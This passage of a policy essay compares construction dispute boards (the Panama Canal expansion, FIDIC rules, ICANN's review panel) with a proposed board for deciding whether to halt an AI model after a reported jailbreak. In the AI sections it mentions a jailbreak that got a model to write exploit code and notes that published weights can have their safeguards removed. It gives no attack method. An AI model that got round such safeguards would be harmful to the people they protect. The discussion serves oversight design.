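The parties used a heavily amended FIDIC contract with a three-member standing board, described in detail in *The Expansion of the Panama Canal and Its Ruling International Contract* (Nuviala Lapieza, 2017). The consortium nominated Pierre Genton, an engineer based in Switzerland, and the authority nominated Robert Smith, an American engineer and lawyer. The two sides agreed on Peter Chapman, an engineer and barrister, as chair, and split the fees equally. The contract required all three members to be independent, and Smith and Chapman had each served on about 35 boards. However, Smith dissented from several of the board's decisions. He may have had the better argument, but parties tend to notice when the losing side nominated the dissenter.

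The biggest early dispute was over basalt, which the consortium planned to dig from the site on the Pacific side and use to make concrete. In February 2011 the consortium complained that the basalt was worse than the tender documents had indicated, so it had to adapt its processing plant and look for rock elsewhere. It also blamed the authority for taking too long to approve the concrete mix. The authority did not reject the basalt claim until May 2013, although the contract gave it 42 days to respond unless the consortium agreed to a longer period.

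Around the start of 2015 the board awarded the consortium $234 million of the $463 million and 176 of the 265 extra days it had claimed. The consortium's chief executive said the board had recognised the merit of its claims, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Dispute Board says Panama Canal has to pay $234m to GUPC consortium*. The authority's head, Jorge Quijano, said the decision was not necessarily the end of the matter. In March both sides went to arbitration. The authority paid in the meantime, unlike the Indonesian gas company that refused to pay its contractor for years.

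On 25 September 2020 the arbitrators rejected the consortium's claims about the basalt, the concrete mix and the extra time, and ordered it to return the money. News reports give several different figures for this ruling, but the accounts in the Panama Canal Authority's *2020 Annual Report* (2022) explain most of them:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $234 million | The board's main award, as first reported |
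| $244.1 million | What the authority paid under that decision |
| $265.3 million | The same payment, plus $14.8 million and $6.4 million paid under two other board decisions |
| $244.7 million | The $265.3 million, less $20.6 million that the arbitrators found the authority owed |

The accounts do not explain why the authority paid about $10 million more than the reported award, though interest or a later adjustment might account for the difference. *Eleventh Circuit Enforces US$270 Million International Arbitration Award*, by the authority's lawyers at Vinson & Elkins, gives a total of about $270 million by including a large part of the authority's legal costs.

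The arbitrators awarded the $20.6 million mainly for on-site laboratories and unexpectedly bad ground. The board's two smaller decisions, worth $21.2 million together, appear to have covered the same issues. If so, the arbitrators nearly matched the board's total on the two smaller claims and disagreed with it completely on the large one.

Arbitrators also agreed with the board in rejecting a claim over a cofferdam, a temporary barrier that keeps water out of a building site. The claim stood at $192.8 million when they ruled in 2017 (MarineLink's *Panama Canal Wins $193 mln Arbitration* (2017)). The board may have awarded too little for labour costs. Sacyr's *GUPC to receive $35 million more from ACP* presents a later ruling as adding $35 million to the board's award. The Maritime Executive's *International Chamber of Commerce Dismisses 671 Million Claim* describes the same ruling more cautiously,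 as a possible further payment that depends on another arbitration.

### The challenges that followed

The consortium next challenged the arbitrators, having learned that some of them had worked together on other cases without disclosing it. The International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration court agreed that they should have disclosed more but found no reason to remove them, according to Justia's *Grupo Unidos por el Canal v. Autoridad del Canal de Panama* (2023). In November 2020 the consortium asked a federal court in Florida to set the ruling aside, and the court refused. The consortium appealed over the arbitrators' conduct, not the quality of the rock. An appeals court upheld the refusal in August 2023, twelve and a half years after the first complaint about the basalt, and the consortium then petitioned the Supreme Court.

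Sacyr had also brought a claim against Panama itself in 2018, under a treaty that protects Spanish investors. It argued that the authority had withheld what it knew about the basalt and about the earthquake standard for the lock gates. On 31 October 2025 a tribunal dismissed the claim, which had grown to more than $2.6 billion. As Wolters Kluwer explains, the majority held that the authority had acted as a customer and not used the powers of a state. It also found too little evidence of deliberate concealment, and said it would have treated as closed any questions already settled in the earlier arbitrations.

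One arbitrator, Horacio Grigera Naón, thought a state that hides important information from bidders could breach the treaty even when it acts as a customer. He still agreed that Sacyr should lose. The tribunal ordered Sacyr to pay nearly $6.4 million in costs (Arnold & Porter (2025)).

Other claims were still open at that point. HFW's *Think Before You Elevate* (2025) mentions a separate treaty claim by Webuild for $2.2 billion. The Panama Canal Authority's accounts for the year to September 2025 list one more arbitration under the contract, worth about $3.96 billion, with hearings due in early 2026.

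### Failure or design

Critics of the board can point to its largest dispute. The board's three experts visited the site regularly, yet arbitrators later rejected their decision. A public body went without a quarter of a billion dollars for more than five years, and both sides paid to argue the same case twice. Writing before the 2020 ruling, Nuviala Lapieza called the contract's disputes clause its "true Achilles heel", partly because the parties had challenged the board's decisions almost automatically.

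However, an interim-binding decision is supposed to be provisional. The board awarded the contractor money while it was still building the locks, which opened in June 2016. The arbitrators ruled four years later, and the authority then won its money back. The reversal doesn't prove that the board was foolish, because the arbitrators had years to consider the evidence, while the board normally had at most 84 days.

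The second argument is better, but it probably overstates the board's role in keeping the work going. The consortium had already stopped work in early 2014, nearly a year before the board's decision, and resumed only after a financial agreement that March. It also received far more in advances from the authority than the $234 million the board awarded it. In December 2018 arbitrators ordered it to repay $847.6 million of those advances, according to Seatrade Maritime. The locks might well have opened without the board's award.

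So the provision for correcting mistakes worked, though slowly, but the board was much less successful at ending disputes. Global Arbitration News' *Grupo Unidos por el Canal v. Autoridad del Canal de Panama* reports at least seven arbitrations on a project that finished 20 months late. In 2014 the parties added faster procedures for claims under $50 million and for some claims about delay, but by 2017 they had used neither.

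### Why the money could come back

Requiring a party to comply first and argue later is fair only if that party can be fully compensated when it turns out to have been right. For a payment, the other side must still be able to return the money with interest.

In Panama this was not guaranteed, because a company formed to build one set of locks may have few assets once it has built them. Moreno (2020), in *Panama Canal Authority Wins $265 Million Arbitration Case Against Expansion Project Contractor*, reported that the consortium no longer existed, though its company was still pursuing claims five years later. The consortium's three European members had joined the arbitration as claimants, so the order to repay bound them too. The authority thought them creditworthy enough to set aside only $45,000 against the risk of not recovering $244.7 million. By June 2021 the debt was no longer on the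 balance sheet in the Panama Canal Authority's *Interim Financial Statements* (2021), which suggests that they had paid.

The $265.3 million is the total of the three original payments, so it includes no interest. At an illustrative rate of 4% a year, simple interest over five and a half years would have come to about $58 million. The parties had planned better for the advances, where a bank had guaranteed the interest on late repayment. The arbitrators let the authority collect $13.2 million under that guarantee.

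Extra time is harder to take back than money, because the contractor has already used it. But a contract can require the contractor to pay for finishing late. In the same arbitration, the authority claimed $54.6 million for delay, and the arbitrators left that claim for a later case.

### What can be undone in AI

Applying this to AI is an inference, and the main difficulty is that one of the two possible mistakes is much harder to remedy than the other. If a board wrongly takes a model offline, the developer loses sales and its users lose a tool, but somebody could in principle compensate them. If the board wrongly leaves the model running and a criminal uses it to steal a hospital's records, nobody can make the records secret again.

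How much a later ruling can repair also depends on how the developer supplies the model. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. In a contract with a single customer, the two sides can agree in advance who pays for a mistake, but the developer may be unable to switch off a copy installed on the customer's systems. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, anyone who downloads them can keep them, copy them and remove the safeguards.

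| How the developer supplies the model | If the board wrongly leaves it available | If the board wrongly withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Access through its own servers | It can switch the model off, but attackers keep whatever they have obtained | Service can resume, but users have lost the time |
| Contract with one customer | The customer can stop using it, if it has a substitute | The loss is mostly money, which the contract can divide |
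| Published weights | Nobody can recall the copies | The developer can still publish later |

A board could reasonably order a developer to delay publishing weights and hear its objections afterwards. It should not order a developer to publish at once while a regulator appeals, because a successful appeal could not undo the release. With a hosted model, both kinds of order can make sense. Even a contract with one customer needs care if the customer is an army, because a refund cannot undo a death if an autonomous weapon kills someone by mistake.

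Construction contracts use guarantees to make repayment more likely, and American courts do something similar. A company that asks a court to stop a rival's activity before trial must normally put up security in case the order turns out to be wrong, though the federal government is exempt. An AI contract could require the same of a deployer that wanted a model suspended, but this might discourage useful warnings. Amazon's researchers might have hesitated to report the Fable 5 jailbreak if their employer could have ended up paying for the shutdown. A safer rule would require security only from a party that asks for a long halt, and never for a report.

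### A rule for temporary halts

A simple rule can help decide whether a halt is worth its cost. It compares the expected harm the halt would prevent with what the halt would cost:

*probability that the danger is real × harm the halt would prevent > daily cost of the halt × number of days*

In an invented example, a jailbreak has a 1% chance of being dangerous, a halt would prevent $10 billion of harm if it is, and each day offline costs $20 million. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so a halt is worth ordering only if it lasts less than five days. A three-day halt would cost $60 million, while an 18-day halt, as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted, would cost $360 million. These figures don't show whether the real order was justified, because the government has not published its estimate of the danger.

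The harm in the rule has to be harm that this halt would prevent. If a fix takes 18 days but the model comes back after three, an attacker may only have to wait. The halt is then useful mainly for giving experts time to find out whether the danger is real.

Suppose the board stops the model for three days of testing and keeps it offline for the other 15 only if the tests confirm the danger. The first three days cost $60 million. The other 15 would cost $300 million and have a 1% chance of being needed, so they add $3 million to the expected cost. The total of $63 million is well below the $100 million of expected harm. The board can therefore afford a short halt with the option of extending it, even though a full 18-day halt would be too expensive to order on the first day.

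This depends heavily on good tests. If they missed half of all real dangers, the expected cost would rise to about $112 million, and leaving the model running would be cheaper. The tests also need to be fast, because six days of testing would cost $120 million, more than the expected harm, before the board had learned anything.

### What the rule leaves out

The daily cost of a halt should include more than the developer's lost sales. The June order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Attackers could go on using other models, so in a bad case a halt could help them more than it helped the people it was meant to protect. In the invented example, if losing the tool cost defenders $5 million a day, the longest worthwhile halt would fall from five days to four.

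A narrower order may avoid much of this. If the developer could block only the dangerous capability, or keep the model available to vetted defenders, the cost might fall to $2 million a day. A halt of up to 50 days would then be worthwhile, if it still prevented the same harm.

The rule also adds everyone's gains and losses together, even though the developer that loses $60 million from a halt may have little connection to the hospital the halt protects. Somebody still has to decide whether the developer should bear the whole cost of a false alarm.

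A more basic objection is that expected cost is the wrong measure when the harm could be catastrophic. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. That is reasonable for a government that makes many such decisions, because its gains and losses should roughly average out. It is much less reasonable if one mistake could kill millions of people, since later good decisions would not make up for it. Someone who takes this view would accept longer halts than the rule allows, and might refuse to put a price on the deaths.

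The usual reply, that extreme harms can justify almost anything, depends on small probabilities that nobody can measure for something that has never happened. A 1-in-100,000 chance of $100 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, enough to justify a 50-day halt at $20 million a day. If the chance is really 1 in 10 million, the same calculation justifies only half a day. An official who wanted a model offline could therefore choose whichever probability supported the halt.

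Both sides have a point. A partial compromise would let officials order a halt of a few days on weak evidence if the possible harm was catastrophic, but require stronger evidence for each extension. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on a provisional order looks long by this standard. At $20 million a day, a 45-day halt would cost $900 million, which the simple rule would justify only if the halt had at least a 9% chance of preventing $10 billion in harm. Congress might reasonably accept a lower chance when many lives are at stake, but it would have to decide how much lower.

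## How a dispute would move from first warning to final ruling

A halt of a few days helps only if someone can find out by then whether the danger is real. Construction boards normally take longer than that to give a formal decision, but many building-site disagreements end much earlier, in talks between the two sides, before the Engineer, or at one of the board's regular meetings.

### Before there is a formal dispute

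People on site normally try to settle a problem themselves before they involve anyone senior. According to Jones, an unsettled issue at Hong Kong's Chek Lap Kok airport went to an engineer and then to the project director. A party that was still unhappy had ten days to take it to the board.

FIDIC's contracts give the middle step to the Engineer, who normally acts for the employer. When handling a claim, however, the Engineer must "act neutrally between the Parties" and decide without asking the employer's permission, under FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Plant and Design-Build* (2017). The Engineer talks to the two sides, together or separately, and makes a determination only if they cannot agree. The 2017 contracts set deadlines for both steps, whereas the 1999 contracts set none for the determination itself, according to Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2017 Books Clause 3 The Engineer*. In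 an AI dispute, the developer's own safety team would be in much the same position, since it knows the model best and can answer first, but the developer pays its salaries.

The same contract has a much faster rule for instructions from the Engineer that the contractor thinks will make the works less safe. The contractor must object before starting the work, and the Engineer then has seven days to confirm, change or withdraw the instruction. If the Engineer does not respond, the instruction counts as withdrawn. The deadline can probably be this short because the question is narrow and the work has not begun.

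The board can also help informally if the parties jointly ask. *Roles of Dispute Avoidance/Adjudication Board (DAAB)* (Shiwakoti, 2025), a set of training slides, explains the 2017 rules for this. The request cannot concern a matter that the Engineer is still dealing with, unless both parties agree. On a three-member board, all three members must take part, but they can give their view in a meeting, on a video call or in a short note. If the parties want informal help during a formal hearing, the board must adjourn the hearing first. In principle, this keeps the board's informal help separate from its formal hearings.

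### Whether early help works

Jones thinks this early work distinguishes boards from arbitration and mediation. A problem is easiest to solve before people commit to a position, and they may behave better simply because a board is watching. He cites figures from the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation in which 70% to 80% of projects with boards, over about ten years, sent them no disputes.

The Foundation's figures don't show why a project had no referrals. The board may have calmed the parties, the project may have been easy, or the parties may have ignored the board and saved their claims for later. To measure what boards prevent, researchers would need to know how many disputes arose on similar projects without boards, and nobody seems to have that number. In the King's College survey, even board members and the companies that used boards disagreed about how much the boards had prevented.

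Supporters often cite the Ertan hydroelectric project in China, where none of the board's 40 recommendations led to arbitration. By Jones's account, the parties adopted all 40 during their final negotiations, so the board evidently gave them a good basis for a settlement. It is less clear that the board settled disputes as they arose, which is the main purpose of a standing board.

Parties may also not ask for help. Reed Smith's *To DAAB or not to DAAB* (2019) points out that the most widely used of the 1999 contracts already let a standing board give an opinion if both sides wanted one. Yet a practitioner writing for the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) found that parties had generally not used their boards to stop issues from becoming disputes. The 2017 contracts put more emphasis on this use of boards but still let either side refuse. An AI board would do better to let one side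 request an early opinion on its own, since a company that badly needs one may be facing an agency that will not talk.

### Boards that came too late

The board must already exist for any of this to happen. Reed Smith warns that when the parties appoint a board late, its members have to learn the project while judging it. Some parties then treat the board as a formality on the way to arbitration. Others ambush their opponents with a mass of documents, or bring so many connected claims at once that 84 days is not enough to decide them.

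A dispute over a road contract shows how slowly a reluctant party can move. In June 2006 a state motorway company, apparently in Romania, hired a French firm to repair 76 kilometres of national road. The firm had finished by the end of 2010, and in March 2011 it announced that it would take a claim for about €21 million to a board that did not yet exist.

The Tribunal fédéral's *4A_124/2014* (2014), a judgment of Switzerland's highest court, records what followed. The state company rejected all four of the firm's candidates before accepting a nominee. Each side had a member by May, but the two members did not suggest a chair until October. The state company accepted him the following March, and he then disclosed a conflict of interest. The parties agreed on a replacement in June 2012 but still had not signed the agreement setting the members' terms and fees. In July, after more than 16 months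 without a working board, the firm gave up and began arbitration.

The state company now wanted a board. It urged the French firm to sign, asked FIDIC's president to complete the appointments, and argued that the arbitrators had no power to hear the case until a board had ruled. Most of the arbitrators thought the board was optional. The court disagreed, because treating the board as optional would make the whole procedure "an empty shell". But the court still accepted the arbitration because it could not blame the firm for losing patience. Glover, in *FIDIC Dispute Adjudication Boards*, also quotes the judges' doubt that a board could have achieved much by then, since the road was finished and both sides' positions were fixed.

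An English judge was stricter later that year. Peterborough City Council had hired a company to build a solar energy plant and claimed a £1.3 million price reduction, saying the plant produced too little power. The contract provided for an ad hoc board, but in August 2014 the council sued instead. It argued that a board would be too "rough and ready" for such a complex case and that the loser would go to court anyway. The judge had some sympathy for this argument, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Peterborough City Council v Enterprise Managed Services Ltd*, but he put the lawsuit on hold because the council could have foreseen complex disputes when it agreed to a board.

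The two courts also disagreed about when a board exists. The English judge required only that the members had been appointed, and thought a court could fill in a missing fee. The Swiss court also required a signed agreement, so a party could block a board by declining to sign. The 1999 contracts let a dispute skip the board if there was none "in place". The English judge thought this exception was probably meant for contracts with standing boards, so a party to such a contract might escape the board by never appointing one.

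FIDIC closed most of these gaps in 2017. If a party will not appoint a member, FIDIC can do so, unless the contract gives that power to someone else. Pinsent Masons regards this as the fix for a common breakdown under the older text. Once the member is appointed, the parties are treated as having signed the members' agreement, even if they have not. Saving up disputes is also riskier, because the Engineer's determination becomes final unless a party that objects takes the dispute to the board within 42 days. But a dispute can still go straight to arbitration if there is no board, as Aceris Law notes.

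Under the standard contracts the World Bank adopted in 2019, a project cannot officially start until it has a board, and the employer's half of the board's fees comes out of the loan. Requiring a board before the start is probably the most useful idea here for AI. A licence, or a contract between a developer and a cloud company, could make a working board a condition of launching a model.

In one of Shiwakoti's training exercises, a state agency ignores even FIDIC's appointment, arguing that only a judge can decide matters for the state. A security agency could make the same argument against an AI board, and its case would be stronger if it had never agreed to the board.

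### ICANN's missing panel

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, has had the same trouble with appointments. Anyone who thinks ICANN has harmed them by breaking its own rules can ask for an independent review by three panelists. ICANN's *Establishment of Standing Panel for Independent Review Process Home* explains that the bylaws call for a standing panel to choose them from. ICANN's board voted to create one in April 2013. It did not name the 12 members until September 2024, according to Murphy (2024) in *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*.

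The delay mattered to DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA Trust), which wanted to run the .africa domain and challenged ICANN's treatment of its application. In February 2014, ICANN refused to pause its work on competing applications and called the grounds for the challenge "exceedingly weak", as quoted in the IRP Panel's *Final Declaration* (2015), the ruling that ended the review. With no standing panel, nobody was ready to hear an urgent request. In a filing that March, DCA Trust (2014) quoted an email from the body that administers the reviews, telling it to wait until its own case had a panel.

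Once formed, that panel ordered ICANN to hold off on .africa and blamed the emergency on ICANN's failure to follow its own bylaws, according to the news site Domain Incite. ICANN replied that the bylaws also covered cases without a standing panel. Applicants had signed away their right to sue, so the review was their last appeal. The panel later called ICANN's unexplained delay evidence that "a self-policing regime at ICANN is insufficient". In July 2015 it ruled for DCA Trust.

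ICANN's panel is only partly comparable to a joint board. Its members are mostly lawyers who judge, after the event, whether ICANN followed its own rules. They do not follow the work or try to prevent disputes, and they would be poorly equipped to test a jailbreak. The panel is much more useful as a warning about appointments, because ICANN had a large part in deciding when its own reviewers would be appointed. Domain Incite blames the delay on years of lethargy at ICANN, and a well-meaning AI company or agency could easily be just as slow.

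### How the time limits compare

Construction and AI work to very different time limits:

| Time limit or event | Length | What happens in that time |
|---|---|---|
| FIDIC Engineer, after a claim | 42 days, then 42 more | The Engineer seeks agreement, then makes a determination |
| FIDIC board, after a referral | 84 days | The board gives a decision with reasons |
| FIDIC Engineer, after a safety objection | 7 days | The Engineer confirms, changes or withdraws the instruction |
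| Fable 5, from release to order | 3 days | Amazon's researchers report a jailbreak and the government acts |
| Fable 5, from order to the end of controls | 18 days | Anthropic builds a new classifier and negotiates |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | The government examines a model before trusted partners get it |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A large developer reports a critical safety incident |

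If a FIDIC Engineer had taken up the Fable 5 dispute on 12 June, and the Engineer and then the board had each used all the time allowed, the board would have decided on 27 November, nearly five months after the model came back.

The AI periods measure different things, so together they do not form a procedure. The 30 days of voluntary government access would be a good time for a board to make the equivalent of a construction board's first site visit. Its members could read the test results, learn how the safeguards work and hear where the developer and officials already disagree.

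New York's reporting deadline takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It sets when a problem must be reported to the state, but not how to decide what to do about it. The deadline might not have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak, because researchers found the problem and there are no public reports that it hurt anyone.

### A ladder for a disputed jailbreak

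The following procedure is inferred from practice in the construction industry, and its deadlines are guesses about what is practical. It assumes that the board already exists, that its members have security clearance, and that the developer has registered the safety framework and severity levels that will apply.

| Stage | Deadline after referral | What happens | Date for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
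| Shared evidence | 1 day | The developer, regulator and board all receive the prompts and the model's answers | 13 June |
| Provisional finding | 3 days | Board members test the technique and report what it adds | 15 June |
| Reasoned decision | 14 days | The board rules after a full hearing | 26 June |
| Review | Afterwards | Courts consider the law, and legislators consider the policy | From 26 June |

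Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, which covers part of the first stage, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. But companies may hesitate to share everything. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse where companies and the government could exchange information about software flaws. Latham & Watkins warns that the order does not address whether the public could obtain what companies submit, or whether officials could later use it against them.

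Construction contracts increasingly treat talks with a board as "without prejudice", meaning neither side can use them against the other in a later case. An AI board could protect a developer's early explanations in the same way, but not the facts of the jailbreak, because a regulator has to be able to act on them.

For the provisional finding, three members would run the technique on the disputed model and on others already available. They would report whether it works, on how many kinds of task, and what it lets an attacker do with the disputed model that they could not do with the others. Choosing the three from a pool of members would help. The board for Hong Kong's airport had six members and a convenor to cover about 20 contracts, and one or three of them heard each dispute according to its subject.

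The board would issue a reasoned decision after a hearing at which each side could question the other's experts. The decision would bind a developer and a deployer that had agreed to be bound. A regulator would receive it as advice and have two days to follow it or explain in writing why not. A court, with access to the board's findings, could then decide whether the regulator had acted lawfully. Legislators, or a regulator acting under their instructions, would still choose the baseline for comparison.

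The developer, the deployer and the regulator could each refer a jailbreak to the board without the others' agreement. Outside researchers and those at risk, such as the hospital, could send evidence to the board, which could open a provisional review on its own. Otherwise, a developer and a deployer that both wanted the model online could keep the problem from reaching the board. World Bank projects offer a modest precedent for protecting people, many of whom never signed the contract. Where the risk of gender-based violence is high, Shiwakoti explains, the project's board has to verify that the contractor is meeting its obligations to prevent sexual exploitation and harassment.

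A regulator with the legal power to order a halt could still do so at once, and a deployer could suspend the model on its own service. The regulator's order would last three days, until the provisional finding, and each extension would need stronger evidence. The parties would also have to agree in advance what happens if the board is late. Under FIDIC's seven-day rule, silence counts as withdrawal of the instruction. That is cautious when the instruction may be dangerous, but it would be reckless to let a halt lapse this way. Letting the halt continue in full would give officials a reason to slow the board down. A reasonable compromise would be to narrow the halt to the affected capability if the board misses its deadline.

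Secret evidence need not delay the provisional finding. The developer can usually see what its own model did, so the prompts are rarely secret from it, though officials' intelligence about a particular attacker may well be. The board could report on the prompts first and hear the intelligence later in a closed session, where a lawyer with security clearance would argue the developer's side without revealing the evidence to the developer. The board would state in its published decision whether the result depended on secret evidence.

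### Fable 5 on the ladder

The dispute would have begun much as it did, with the order on Friday 12 June. By Saturday evening, Anthropic and the board would have had Amazon's full report. Over the weekend, three members would have tried to produce the same exploit code with other models. Anthropic had its first test results on the day of the order and eventually listed eight models that could write the code, so it seems realistic that the members could have finished their check by Monday, provided they already had access to the models.

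If the members had confirmed Anthropic's results, the government would have had to lift or narrow the halt on Monday 15 June, or give reasons for extending it. Anthropic could probably have sent every request about software flaws to Opus 4.8, as it does with blocked requests, and kept the rest of Fable 5 running. Most users would then have had the model back about two weeks sooner. If the members had found a danger that Anthropic had missed, the model would have stayed offline, and the public would have known why.

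The reasoned decision would have been due on 26 June, four days before the government lifted all the controls, so almost all the time the ladder could have saved would have come from the provisional finding. In a dispute this short, having board members ready before launch matters more than how much power the board has at the end.

### Where the ladder would still fail

The government might not take part. The court held Peterborough's council, also a public body, to the board procedure because it had signed a contract as a customer, but a regulator usually won't have signed any contract. Without a statute, officials could ignore the three-day limit, and a developer would have little basis for asking a court to enforce it.

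Even a quick, accurate finding might not have satisfied an official whose main worry was how soon someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards.

Three days is also too long if attackers are already using a jailbreak. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to devastate power grids or banks, it would start work on a defence as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A board could do little in such a case except review the response afterwards.

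Too many referrals could overwhelm the board. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and a board that examined every jailbreak would soon miss its deadlines. The board would have to take only serious cases on which the parties disagreed, and limit how many each party could refer at once. Otherwise, a party that wanted delay could refer twenty minor cases.

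Late warnings are harder to deal with. Under FIDIC's contracts, a party that waits too long to raise a claim loses the right to it, which discourages parties from saving claims up. But a board could not sensibly ignore a dangerous jailbreak because somebody reported it late, so a regulator could hold back several reports and produce them when it wanted something else from the developer. The board could make the regulator explain the delay, but would still have to look at the evidence.

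The ladder would have helped even less in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, because no test result would have resolved the Department's objection to a supplier limiting the Department's lawful uses of a model.
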